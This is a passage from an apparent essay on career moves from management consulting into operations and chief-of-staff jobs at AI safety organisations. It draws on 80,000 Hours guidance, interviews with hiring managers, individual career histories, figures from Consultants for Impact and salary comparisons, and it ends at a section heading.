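The Effective Altruism and Consulting Network, now called Consultants for Impact, came closest to replying. In its 2022 guide, which draws on more than 15 consultants, Agarwalla and colleagues call consulting a promising path for many people. They think it gives people responsibility unusually early, teaches them to learn new subjects quickly and lets them try several industries before committing to one.

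They still agree with Todd about a lot. They send readers to his article, take most of their alternatives from it, and accept that people who want to reduce existential risks may have more direct ways to prepare. They also warn that firms expect new consultants to work across several industries, which could delay specialisation by a few years.

The network's best example of skills carrying over is Jan-Willem van Putten, who joined a 2021 programme for people founding charities. Van Putten told Agarwalla, Grabaak and Lichy that consulting had been a head start over the other participants, because it makes people comfortable breaking a research question into parts and building rough numerical models. Jona, who commented on their post, had talked to several organisations that seemed especially excited about hiring former consultants, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism.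 These accounts help balance Bollard's, though the guide probably missed people whose moves went badly.

The network's figures also show how hard it is for consultants to follow Todd's advice to steer towards projects on AI or policy. Junior consultants have little say over their projects for the first year or two. Agarwalla, Grabaak and Glade estimate, very roughly, that 1–10% of projects are relevant to any one person's goals. Someone who did eight three-month projects in two years would therefore get less than one relevant project on average. Managers have more control, and those in the network's survey had spent at least half of the past 6 to 12 months on projects they considered impactful.

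The network also gives senior consultants little reason to stay in consulting just to donate. It uses an estimate from 80,000 Hours that one more leader working directly on these problems is worth $3–10 million. A partner who gave away $500,000 a year would need 6–20 years to match that. The estimate is little more than a guess, but the consultants and their critics mostly agree that donating is a weak reason to stay.

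### Newer advice for graduates

In 2023, 80,000 Hours rewrote its career guide, which is mainly for people aged 18–24. *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) says that the group no longer considers it a mistake to forgo transferable career capital, and that readers should instead get good at something useful. It explains that the old focus on such capital might have led people to neglect experience such as working in an AI lab.

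The current version is a little more favourable to consulting. In 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, which cites data from 2025, Todd says that many people the organisation has worked with learned a lot in consulting, finance and law before moving to something more meaningful, and he rejects the idea that talented people are simply lost to those fields. But he adds that there are often faster routes, and that AI could easily replace junior staff who mostly make slides.

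Part of the case for smaller employers is a calculation about promotion. Suppose an organisation has one manager for every five junior staff, managers stay for nine years and juniors for three, and the organisation doesn't grow. The manager's job then has about a one in three chance of opening up during a junior's stay, and five juniors could fill it, so each has a one in 15 chance of promotion. If the organisation instead doubles in size every three years, it needs another manager, and the existing one may also move up, so the chance rises to about one in three.

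But a consulting firm isn't much like the first of these organisations. It pushes out people who don't advance, so places open up quickly. If about half of people are promoted at each stage, as the consultant told 80,000 Hours in 2015, an analyst might have a better chance of promotion at McKinsey than at the fast-growing nonprofit. The nonprofit's advantage is more that someone promoted there will have to manage the same people for years.

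### The 2026 review

80,000 Hours wrote its 2026 review of management and operations jobs mostly for people with several years of experience. It lists senior jobs in strategy consulting, tech, recruiting and other nonprofits as useful experience. It is especially keen on people who have worked in small teams or run their own programmes inside a large firm. Candidates also need deep knowledge of AI safety and motivation to work on it.

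It isn't clear how much knowledge counts as deep. 80,000 Hours recommends 11 readings and offers advice calls, partly because experienced people often need to learn about the field in a few hours, not a few weeks. A few hours might be enough for a consultant to decide whether to apply, but it is hardly enough to prepare them to stand in for the head of an organisation.

This advice need not conflict with Todd's, since an organisation can value consulting experience without thinking that graduates should go into consulting. A 22-year-old with an offer from Bain has to decide whether consulting is the best use of the next few years, while a 34-year-old who has spent six years running teams there only has to decide what to do with the experience.

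Todd made much the same distinction in 2019. Todd wrote that people who had been in consulting for two or three years probably had "some great career capital" and should consider policy jobs or operations management at organisations that do a lot of good. Todd also thought consulting was most useful for practical people heading for operations or government. The 2026 review sets a higher standard for seniority, so someone who leaves after two years as an analyst could find Todd's article more encouraging.

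The review also gives graduates a reason to skip consulting. 80,000 Hours says many organisations have trained and promoted their junior staff because experienced people who understand the field are so hard to find. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the leaders on questions of strategy. A graduate who joined a nonprofit at 22 might therefore be running its operations at 27, about when a peer at McKinsey would first lead a team.

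The two pieces of advice are less consistent about flexibility. In 2019 Todd thought flexibility had become less valuable, partly because 80,000 Hours was more confident about which problems were most pressing. But the jobs it emphasised within those problems have since changed. Its favoured careers in 2019 leaned towards policy and research, although employers were already asking for managers and operations staff. By 2026 it described senior management and operations as the main bottleneck. Someone who turned down BCG in 2019 to become a think-tank researcher may now understand AI policy very well but never have run anything, while someone who instead joined a nonprofit of five people and helped it grow to 30 has the experience 80,000 Hours now rates most highly.

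## How do hiring managers judge former consultants?

Hiring managers at AI safety organisations have said very little in public specifically about former consultants. Most of their comments are about experienced people from outside the field, a group that also includes civil servants, lawyers and product managers. When a manager complains about hiring outsiders, readers usually can't tell whether any of them were consultants.

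No named hiring manager seems to have said publicly how well the former consultants they hired performed. Sidhu-Brar came closest to addressing consultants directly, suggesting that some who applied for an operations job wrote too much about transferable experience, but that was a criticism of their applications, not their work. The only favourable evidence is Jona's second-hand impression that Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism were keen to hire former consultants.

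Employers' hiring choices also show what they think of former consultants. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, has a people and operations manager, Joping Chai, who had worked at BCG X, BCG's technology arm. Chai came from outside the AI safety community. But Chai had also worked for the shopping company Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for a panel discussion. Apollo may have valued those jobs more than the one at BCG X.

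### Interviews with people who hire

The most useful evidence is an interview study that Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili published in 2026. They approached about 20 organisations, heard back from twelve, and got seven interviews and one written response. Two of the interviews were with the same person, so they seem to have heard from only about seven people. These were senior staff, including people in charge of operations, finance and hiring, mostly at field-building and governance groups. Linnik and Ismaili asked them how they found candidates, how they judged fit, and what didn't transfer well from other fields. They used AI for a first pass at sorting the answers by theme, then checked the results by hand.

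Linnik and Ismaili were both trying to get into the field themselves, and they warn that this made them more likely to see a barrier. Linnik had built up operations mainly at architecture and IT consultancies, and Ismaili had worked in data and analytics consulting, so both had a personal reason to think that hiring managers undervalue people like them.

Their main finding about consultants is that hiring managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism find a consulting background hard to interpret. They think the same is true of backgrounds in government, industry and nonprofit management. They don't say how many participants told them this or give an example involving a consultant.

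Hiring managers could misjudge how senior a former consultant was. Consulting firms use the same titles for different ranks, and a hiring manager who has never worked at one may not know whether "led a workstream" means managing four people or working alone on a spreadsheet.

References from consulting firms may not help hiring managers much. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by someone who has hired for effective altruism organisations for over ten years, describes looking for referees who have worked with both the applicant and the hiring manager. The manager then knows the referee's standards and how freely they praise people. A partner at Bain may write a glowing reference, but a nonprofit director who has never met the partner can't tell whether every departing consultant gets one.

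This may partly explain why organisations rely so much on people they know. Four of Linnik and Ismaili's participants said that personal connections were the most common way to find staff, and all but one of the others implied it. Organisations that advertised openly often got few applicants, or applicants without enough context. Participants also complained that AI had made written applications less informative, which makes a recommendation from a trusted colleague more valuable.

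The effect is probably strongest for senior jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, guesses that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. He was commenting on *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), which puts the figure for all paid jobs at 30–50%. If Barnes is right, someone with six years at Bain who relies on job boards could miss most of the jobs that suit them.

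In a comment on Marais's (2026) post *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Ben West, who was looking to hire generalists in June 2026, explained why referrals are attractive. West wants highly skilled people but finds it hard to say so in an advertisement, because "senior" suggests age as much as skill and "highly skilled" mostly tests candidates' confidence. A trusted contact will apply roughly the standard West has in mind, but West accepts that relying on referrals means not hiring anyone outside those contacts' networks.

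Consultants do have one way into such circles through the network Consultants for Impact, which, according to its forum page, works directly with hiring managers in effective altruism to identify strong candidates. A hiring manager who can't interpret a BCG consultant's CV may still trust the network's opinion of it, especially if the network's earlier recommendations worked out.

One participant, who had done more hiring than the others, told Linnik and Ismaili that the strongest signal for operations jobs was experience at a nonprofit, because nonprofits have their own legal obligations and funding cycles. The participant would presumably prefer a former consultant who had spent two years running a charity's finances to one with two more years at McKinsey. This is only one person's opinion, but it fits the case of Habiba Islam, who had worked with nonprofits at PwC before moving to Oxford.

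The interviews were also somewhat encouraging for consultants. Most participants said they would prefer to hire outsiders for operations and programme jobs, and some had seen problems at organisations that didn't. One described operations staff with no operations background, who made decisions the way researchers would and whose work needed correcting. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty and had to learn to manage people from courses and AI tools.

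### How long does it take to learn the context?

Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. Linnik and Ismaili's best example is a senior professional with no experience in AI safety who took a job dealing with outside institutions, learned the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

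However, the job suited an outsider. Someone who already knows how large institutions work has a head start in dealing with them, and colleagues can notice improvements in efficiency fairly quickly. They would take longer to notice that a new COO was spending the budget on the wrong things.

A commenter who had run AI Safety ANZ, a group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring, which they didn't think anyone provides. They suspected that people who claim otherwise have low standards. It is easy to reduce the field's different worldviews to a few bullet points and think you understand them, a mistake the commenter admits to having made.

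A new chief of staff can learn in an afternoon that some groups work with AI companies and others want to stop them. It probably takes longer to learn which allies will object if the organisation takes money from one of those companies, and whether they would be right to.

The commenter thinks employers can either hire outsiders and severely limit how far they can rise, which might suit an accountant who is happy to stay an accountant, or insist on people who share the mission to a reasonable degree and can understand strategy. Even the first option has a drawback, because another organisation may later hire the accountant for a job that needs more context. The commenter had little management experience, having led a group with two part-time organisers, a part-time contractor and an intern. Most consultants who move want broader work than one narrow job, so the first option wouldn't appeal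 to many of them.

When gergo wrote that people can pick up context fairly fast, Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, replied that it could take much longer for senior jobs. He said someone from venture capital might have excellent skills for choosing grants, but would also need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing the risks, and who else was likely to fund them.

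80,000 Hours gives three reasons for wanting context beforehand: better judgement, a closer fit with the culture, and less time spent on training. Decisions that need context include which media outlets to work with, how to raise money from donors interested in AI safety, and how much bad publicity to risk in order to move quickly.

Training time is a bigger concern when more people need it. Suppose a director spends three hours a week for twelve weeks teaching a new COO how people in the field think. That is 36 hours, as long as the nonprofit in the earlier example would take to assess six finalists. This seems little time to spend on someone who might stay for several years. But if all 44 of the nonprofit's new hires needed the same attention, it would take 1,584 hours, more than the 1,320 hours it needed to choose them. An organisation can therefore reasonably risk hiring one senior outsider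 while wanting most of its other recruits to know something about the field already.

The need for judgement is harder to avoid, because a COO may have to make important decisions in the first month. The expert who would trade several years of management experience for "strategic taste" was thinking of tasks such as budgeting on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon. This expert might well choose a 27-year-old with five years in the field over a 34-year-old with six years of managing teams at Bain.

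In gergo's view, hiring managers also often choose someone less experienced because they don't want to argue with an older professional about which AI risks matter most. They expect older people to be harder to persuade. That may be true on average, but an employer who assumes it of every older candidate will miss some who would have changed their minds.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Topaz and colleagues' *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* said they had struggled when hiring from outside the field because context mattered a lot. The commenter, who mostly runs educational programmes, found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. Topaz and colleagues also think that programme managers and similar staff need enough context to spot valuable opportunities that an outsider would miss.

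People probably disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. gergo thinks context matters less in operations, marketing and information security, and more in fundraising, field-building and management. But Linnik and Ismaili's participants disagreed even about the research manager job. One thought a strong project manager without research context would struggle, while another thought a few weeks would be enough.

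Context matters a great deal in the chief-of-staff jobs that former consultants apply for. gergo describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, was rejected in the first round and couldn't understand why. Shortly afterwards, the applicant went to an effective altruism conference and told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." The missing context seems obvious once someone has seen it, though one conference probably wasn't enough to prepare them for the job.

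### Unfamiliar words or weak commitment?

Linnik and Ismaili also suggest that hiring managers may mistake a lack of context for a lack of mission alignment. Newcomers can care deeply about the danger from AI without knowing how people in the field usually talk about it, and a candidate who uses the right words may only be repeating them.

A former consultant who is asked in an interview why AI risk matters might talk about "low-probability, high-impact events" and "resilience", terms a bank might also use for flood risk. An interviewer who expects to hear about existential risk and timelines could conclude that the consultant doesn't take extinction seriously, even though concern about extinction may be why the consultant left a well-paid job.

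The follow-up study, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, has somewhat better evidence of this problem. Five people on the hiring side independently described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined and which terms they knew. In *Hiring non-EA Talent*, Nesic Skuratova (2024) made a similar complaint about effective altruism as a whole, arguing that asking candidates to show their commitment to the movement limits a talent pool that is already too small.

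David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, said in the comments on gergo's post that he didn't much care whether candidates knew the field's language, people or events. He thought they should know about existential risk and the idea that AI could develop very fast, but needn't have heard the phrase "takeoff speed". He added that people enjoy using a group's private language because it shows they belong, and that this can shut others out.

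However, Kristoffersson considers it very important that candidates take AI risk seriously, think powerful AI may arrive fairly soon and want their work to make a difference. A former consultant who had read widely and concluded that such AI was 40 years away could fail his interview because of that view. He also warned that he might be in a minority among hiring managers, because he had made a special effort to hire outsiders.

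Other employers seem to agree with him about experience. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They would accept a strong record elsewhere instead of years in AI safety, but they wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters. Ideally, candidates' career choices would also reflect this. BlueDot Impact recommends its own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, which is useful advice but also makes attending a particular programme a test of commitment.

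Some of Linnik and Ismaili's participants thought employers didn't need to test mission alignment so much, because anyone who applies for a job with such low pay and uncertain prospects must already care. This argument is reasonable for a McKinsey manager who would take a large pay cut to join a small nonprofit. It is much weaker for a consultant who has just lost their job, or for applicants to Anthropic or the Center for AI Safety, where a chief of staff can earn around $300,000.

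Confusion about vocabulary can't explain every rejection, though. In February 2026, Barnes wrote in reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit jobs that require a lot of context. Someone who doesn't know the word "timelines" may also not have thought about how timelines should affect a budget.

An employer could separate these problems by sending every candidate the same ten pages about its views a week before the interview. The interviewer could then ask each candidate which argument they found weakest and what they would do differently if it were wrong. Consultants should be good at absorbing ten pages in a week, so poor answers would reflect their reasoning or interest more than their vocabulary.

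### What a work test can measure

Participants came closest to agreeing about work tests. These were the most important hiring signal for operations jobs, regardless of participants' views on context and mission alignment. Work tests let an employer judge a consultant's work without knowing what an associate does at BCG.

West gives generalists similar advice. West would rather see them clearly succeed at the work they want to be hired for than write about AI safety in public, as people trying to enter the field are often told to do. West admits that this success can be hard to show in generalist jobs. A consultant's best work probably belongs to a client and is confidential, so it can't go in a portfolio as a designer's work can.

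Employers can test softer skills too. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by an experienced hiring manager, describes a test of about two hours for career advisers at 80,000 Hours. Candidates spend most of it on a call with a staff member, discussing people they might advise. The test is close to the real job, and the interviewer can ask about anything that seems unclear. But it takes a lot of work to prepare and may not be reusable for other jobs.

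The choice of task matters especially for consultants. A timed test that asks for a growth plan based on a page of figures is much like the case interviews they practise before joining their firms. Consultants may do very well on it, yet struggle to settle a dispute between two researchers over a desk. In their second study, Linnik and Ismaili heard of a test that focused on one set of skills when the job mainly needed another. They also heard from an organisation where people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

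An employer hiring a chief of staff could give candidates fifteen messages from a principal's inbox and a page on the principal's priorities. Candidates would decide which messages to answer, pass on or ignore, and draft two of the replies. Halfway through, the principal could phone to say that a major funder had withdrawn. This would test judgement and communication as well as analysis, but it couldn't show how the candidate would handle the principal after a year.

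It is also unclear how much freedom interviewers should have. The experienced hiring manager likes unstructured interviews because the interviewer can follow up on an unexpected strength or weakness. A commenter disagreed, saying that their most successful hires nearly always came from a well-designed process. They were tempted to abandon it mainly because structured interviews are boring. With former consultants, the process may need to keep interviewers from being swayed by charm as well as prejudice, because consultants have years of practice at sounding convincing to people they have just met.

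### What each side expects of a new hire

Linnik and Ismaili say that nobody in the field has systematically tested whether employers should put mission alignment or professional competence first. But the different views lead to different predictions about a capable former consultant who arrives with little context.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context takes a long time to learn | After six months, the consultant still makes choices the principal wouldn't make | The consultant's choices match the principal's within two months |
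| Context takes weeks to learn | The consultant soon catches up on strategy and manages people better than an inexperienced insider | Colleagues keep having to correct the consultant's decisions |
| Mission alignment should come first | A consultant who cares little about the mission leaves sooner or neglects work that nobody checks | They stay as long and work as carefully as committed colleagues |
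| Employers mistake unfamiliar words for weak commitment | Candidates who fail questions about the community do as well in the job as those who pass | They do worse, even with equally good work tests |

An organisation could test the predictions about context with a list of real decisions. Each month, the consultant and a colleague from inside the field would write down how they would make the same ten decisions before hearing the principal's answers. If the consultant agreed with the principal on four in the first month and eight in the third, while the colleague agreed on eight throughout, that would support the view that consultants can learn the context in weeks. Someone else should also judge the answers, because a consultant who has only learned to predict the principal may repeat the principal's mistakes.

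Testing how well employers screen candidates is harder, because they don't normally see what happens to the people they reject. A commenter on *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* suggested letting a few randomly chosen rejected candidates into the next round. Suppose an organisation rejects 180 of 200 applicants but gives nine of those rejected a work test anyway. If two of the nine do as well as the people it chose, it may have missed about 40 good candidates. Nine people are far too few for a precise estimate, but several organisations could combine their results. They could learn more about consultants by choosing only from experienced applicants rejected for lack of context.

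The experienced hiring manager thinks an easier way for employers to check their decisions is to follow what rejected candidates do next, since many find jobs at similar organisations. If someone does excellent work elsewhere, the employer that rejected them can ask whether it made a mistake or whether the jobs were different. This method leaves out people who gave up and went back to consulting, who may include most of the capable outsiders the field never tried out.

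Consultants for Impact may be in the best position to study former consultants, because it has helped more than 30 people move into jobs it considers high-impact, though not all of these jobs are in AI safety. It could ask their managers how long each person took to learn the context, what they still found difficult after a year, and whether the manager would hire them again. It would be better if someone else asked the questions, because the network has an interest in good results.

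Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts are an underused, low-risk way for both sides to see whether someone fits. Most consultants already know how to do good work for six weeks and leave, so an employer may learn little new about them from a six-week contract. The employer could learn more by asking them to set up a hiring process in the first two weeks and run it for the other four.

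## What happens to consultants who try to make the move?

Nobody seems to have counted how many consultants apply to AI safety organisations or how many get jobs there. The evidence is a few career histories, a second set of interviews by Linnik and Ismaili, and some figures from the network that helps consultants change careers. Many of the career histories are only a line or two on an employer's website, and these rarely explain how the person got the job.

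### People who got in

Adam Pastrich runs operations at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns on AI policy. ARI's *Team* page lists three earlier jobs: consultant at BCG, cyber policy adviser at the US Treasury, and director of public sector strategy at Tanium, a software company. The page lists BCG last and seems to put the latest job first, so Pastrich probably held the Treasury and Tanium jobs between BCG and ARI.

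Morgan Plummer, who also worked at BCG, has a senior policy job at ARI. Plummer was BCG's expert on defence and security and had been a senior defence official, so ARI may have hired Plummer more for knowledge of the Pentagon than for consulting experience.

Robinson also had other jobs after Bain. Chai, whom Apollo Research lists as its people and operations manager, has also worked outside consulting. None of these four clearly went straight from a strategy firm into operations or a chief-of-staff job. That fits one of Anthropic's ads, in which it said it preferred consultants who had since worked in operating roles. But someone who went straight from Bain to a junior operations job would be less likely to have a public profile.

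Most of the people who run operations at these organisations come from outside consulting, and the organisations were able to choose people who had already done the job. ARI has six people with operations or chief-of-staff titles, and only Pastrich lists a strategy firm. Its chief of staff had directed operations for a US senator and for the head of the US aid agency. The chief operating officer of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had helped a health organisation grow from 11 to 37 people and managed finances at a charity evaluator, according to the profile *Boston Nyer*. The Center for AI Safety hired a COO who had held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropy, and a vice-president of operations who had worked at Google and a design agency.

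People from other kinds of consulting have described their moves in more detail. Cameron, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, spent about ten years managing data products at consulting firms in finance. Cameron decided to work on AI safety in August 2023 and started as a research manager at MATS 17 months later, after perhaps 20 applications. They now work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

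Some of the delay was Cameron's choice. They had a new baby, didn't want to leave London and would only consider stable, permanent jobs. They had also been thinking of doing technical research, until they began a project on a BlueDot course and realised how rusty they were. Cameron calls this a very important lesson, because it changed which jobs they applied for. Since then, their experience of managing people and projects has helped most.

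Jim Chapman's search took longer. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes how Chapman began it in 2023, at 57, after 30 years in urban-planning consulting and nonprofits. By the end of 2024 Chapman had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 job applications and meetings with about 140 people, and still had no job in the field. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reports that in the first four months of 2025 Chapman looked at 73 more jobs, applied for 27 and had eight interviews with five organisations. After 50 rejections, Chapman became operations director at MATS in June.

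A consultant who works 60 hours a week and can spare five more would need nearly three years to put in 740 hours. In a comment on *Beginning your management consulting career*, an organiser of the network for consultants agrees that people don't leave earlier partly because they lack time to look into other careers.

Some people need less time. Nathan, another of 80,000 Hours' interviewees, became head of finance at Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally, after filling in a general form on its website. But he had managed $20 billion of investments and was applying for a finance job, and employers can recognise relevant experience more easily for finance jobs than for chief-of-staff jobs.

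Stories like these make the move look easier than it is, because people who get in appear on staff pages and give interviews, while most of those who fail go back to work and write nothing. If 40 former consultants apply for a job and one gets it, the staff page will show one successful consultant whether the other 39 were strong or weak candidates. Even Chapman's account, which includes 50 rejections, ends in success. Failures like that of the professional whom Open Philanthropy rejected in the first round rarely become public, and this one did only because gergo wrote about it.

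### People who are still trying

Linnik and Ismaili's second study includes people who hadn't got into AI safety. They did 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with its leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Their backgrounds included consulting, but Linnik and Ismaili don't report separate results for consultants.

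Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the first study, which suggested that hiring managers often misread outsiders. People who felt misread were probably keener to talk. Linnik and Ismaili also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, so the study can't show how many find jobs.

Competition for these jobs can be intense. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Estimates of how long employers initially spend on each applicant range from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading all 670 applications would take between 6 and 56 hours. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on an application may not realise that a BCG project leader has managed a team.

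One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked good enough to go further, while Topaz and colleagues think that zero to five people usually meet the core requirements. Both could be right, because the 20 only had to look good at an early stage. In the work trials where people with impressive CVs did badly, someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. A consultant from a famous firm could do well or badly in such a trial.

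The hiring process can take a long time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This was more than they would expect for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted. Trials that require several days in an office are particularly awkward for people who still have a job, and a consultant who is with a client all week may have to take holiday to attend.

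Employers have some reason to be careful, because a bad chief of staff can do a lot of damage in an organisation of 15 people. Some of the professionals Linnik and Ismaili interviewed said that some employers would rather leave a job empty than hire the wrong person. But leaving a job empty does harm too. If hiring takes eight months and the new person stays for three years, nobody does the job for 18% of those 44 months. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that companies there accept the occasional bad hire and see unfilled jobs as the bigger risk.

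Seven of the 18 professionals came to feel that they couldn't keep going. People who had attended career-change programmes said others in their groups had given up, including some with long experience in technology and financial operations. Five of the 18 had started their own projects, such as consultancies or paid services, and three more were considering it.

Starting an organisation can also lead to a job. Conor McGurk, who had worked in software engineering and done some consulting, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, an AI safety nonprofit, according to Coefficient Giving's *Conor McGurk*. McGurk then became a chief of staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), though on its biosecurity team. Few consultants could count on raising the money to start a nonprofit.

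Rejected candidates wanted feedback most. 80,000 Hours notes that experienced people often get a vague rejection when the real problem is that they didn't show they understood the organisation's priorities. A consultant who doesn't know why they were rejected can't tell whether to read more about AI, get a job running something or stop applying. One person in Linnik and Ismaili's study resorted to describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about mission alignment or competence. Another organisation had tried sending rejected candidates group feedback, sorted by the stage they reached, which would take much less time than writing to 670 people separately.

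More consultants may soon be competing for these jobs. Business Insider reported on their interest in July 2026, and Management Consulted's *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026) quotes what its chief operating officer, Namaan Mian, told the outlet: "Anecdotally, the field is gaining popularity." Management Consulted, which helps people get into consulting, still sees technology, start-ups, private equity and venture capital as the common next steps. Mian's remark is weak evidence of growing interest in AI safety because it is anecdotal and also covers AI governance careers, which could include making sure that a bank's chatbot follows the law. It doesn't show how many consultants have moved into AI safety.

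### A network for consultants

Consultants for Impact began in 2019 as the Effective Altruism Consulting Network and changed its name in May 2024. It gives consultants free career advice, runs weekend retreats and sends out a list of ten suitable jobs every two weeks. It also supports groups inside firms such as McKinsey, BCG and Bain, and recommends candidates to employers.

By the time of the name change, the network had advised hundreds of consultants and, by its own count, supported more than 30 career changes, or roughly six a year since 2019. According to its forum page, *Consultants for Impact*, it has advised more than 500 people individually. If all the career changers were among them, about 6% of the people it advised moved. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since many consultants ask for advice years before they leave.

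A newer profile on a job site, also called *Consultants for Impact*, puts the number of consultants the organisation supports at more than 1,500. This probably includes people who only read the newsletter or belong to a group at work, so the number of advice calls hasn't necessarily tripled. The profile has no newer figure for career changes, but it names some of the places where consultants have gone, including Anthropic, the World Bank, two animal charities and RAND, a research institute that works on AI policy among many other subjects. Given that mix, and because a consultant who joined Anthropic might be working on sales, the number who went into AI safety could be quite small.

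Open Philanthropy has funded the network since 2022. Before that, the network received more than $150,000 from effective altruism funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The count of 30 people doesn't show how many would have moved anyway, and a consultant who signs up for a retreat about leaving consulting is probably already thinking of leaving. If the network has overestimated its effect by a factor of two, as 80,000 Hours once did, it caused about 15 of the 30 moves in five years.

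The network could find out more by choosing attendees by lottery whenever a retreat has too many applicants. Suppose 80 consultants apply for 40 places. Two years later, 8 of the 40 who attended have changed careers, as have 5 of the 40 who weren't chosen. The retreat would seem to have caused about three moves, although with such small numbers the difference could easily be luck. Combining results from several retreats would give a more reliable estimate. This still wouldn't show whether the employers gained much, because each of them might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

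### Contract work as a way in

Some people get in by doing a smaller job first. Renn, who had spent more than ten years in communications at the UN and the Red Cross, did contract work for an AI research lab while looking for a permanent job. After five or six months of searching, she got one at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, and she told 80,000 Hours that she thinks the contract work helped.

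Gabriella Overödder is a closer example of a move into operations. Overödder worked as a sustainability consultant on strategy and communication, then ran Effective Altruism Sweden and did contract work for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, hired Overödder as operations manager and strategy adviser when it had only its two founders, according to *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021). The job was to manage growth to six people by the following summer. Overödder later became chief of staff.

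It's impossible to tell how much the contracts contributed, because Overödder had also run an organisation. But a contract can solve consultants' problem with references, because a director who doesn't know any partners at Bain may well know someone at 80,000 Hours. The consultant also sees how the organisation works before giving up a permanent job. Three months working with a principal should be enough to find out whether the principal wants advice on strategy or mainly help with email.

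But contracts don't suit everyone. Cameron turned down temporary work because of family responsibilities. Someone employed by a large firm may not be free to take on their own client, so they would have to resign or take unpaid leave before knowing whether the contract would lead to further work.

Unpaid work is an even bigger risk. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a former school principal and impact consultant who did some volunteer coaching on the way to a full-time job. But one experienced professional told Linnik and Ismaili about facing high barriers even when offering to volunteer. Volunteering also favours people with savings or a partner who earns. Former consultants are more likely than most to have savings, which may be one of the more useful things they bring from the job. Three of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees had won a career grant or a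 paid fellowship instead.

One interviewee suggested copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme for graduates of any subject. Applicants took a single national test of their ability to write, analyse problems, make recommendations and communicate. Those who passed could work at any federal agency, and then had two paid years to find out whether they and the job were a good match.

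AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but five or six nonprofits could probably share a test. Consultants should do well on it because it covers much of what their firms train them to do. The two years after the test would be more informative, because they would show whether someone who can write a good recommendation can also get a payroll system working.

### How much less would they earn?

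Paid work tests make applying a little less expensive. Chapman earned $1,510 for 27 hours of tests, or about $56 an hour. The salary of the job itself matters more to most consultants. 80,000 Hours says salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but experienced people may be able to earn more elsewhere.

The size of the pay cut depends on the job. FAR.AI's ad for a mid-level post, *Business Operations Manager*, offers $105,000–145,000. The Center for AI Safety offers more in *Chief of Staff (Public Engagement)*, an ad for someone to support the head of one department, but well below what it offers the president's chief of staff. The table compares these jobs with those at GovAI and Anthropic for a consultant who earns $250,000, a round number for illustration. It leaves out bonuses and shares.

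| Job | Advertised salary | Change from $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, business operations manager | $105,000–145,000 | 42–58% less |
| Center for AI Safety, chief of staff for public engagement | $140,000–190,000 | 24–44% less |
| GovAI, DC chief of staff | $148,000–205,000 | 18–41% less |
| Center for AI Safety, chief of staff to the president | $220,000–345,000 | From 12% less to 38% more |
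| Anthropic, chief of staff for national security policy | $295,000–345,000 | 18–38% more |

A junior analyst on $120,000 might not take a pay cut by moving to FAR.AI, and could earn 21% more. Moving early therefore means giving up less pay, but the best-paid jobs in the table require experience that a junior analyst doesn't have. The pay gap may have grown for new consultants, because McKinsey, Bain and BCG raised their starting salaries in October 2026 for the first time in four years, according to Management Consulted.

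Someone worried about the pay cut could try living on the lower salary for a year before applying. If that was bearable, they would also have saved enough to take a three-month contract without knowing what came next.

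## Is a consulting job still worth taking as preparation?

A graduate who accepts an offer from Bain gives up two years of other work for training they don't have yet. A consultant who has been there for two years already has much of that training and has to decide whether a promotion is worth the wait. AI affects both choices because it now does some of the work that juniors used to learn from, and it may leave both people less time to use what they learn.

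Nobody seems to have compared graduates who went into consulting first with similar graduates who went straight into AI safety. The evidence is mostly what recruiters and executives tell journalists, plus one field study by an accounting firm.

### Are the firms still hiring juniors?

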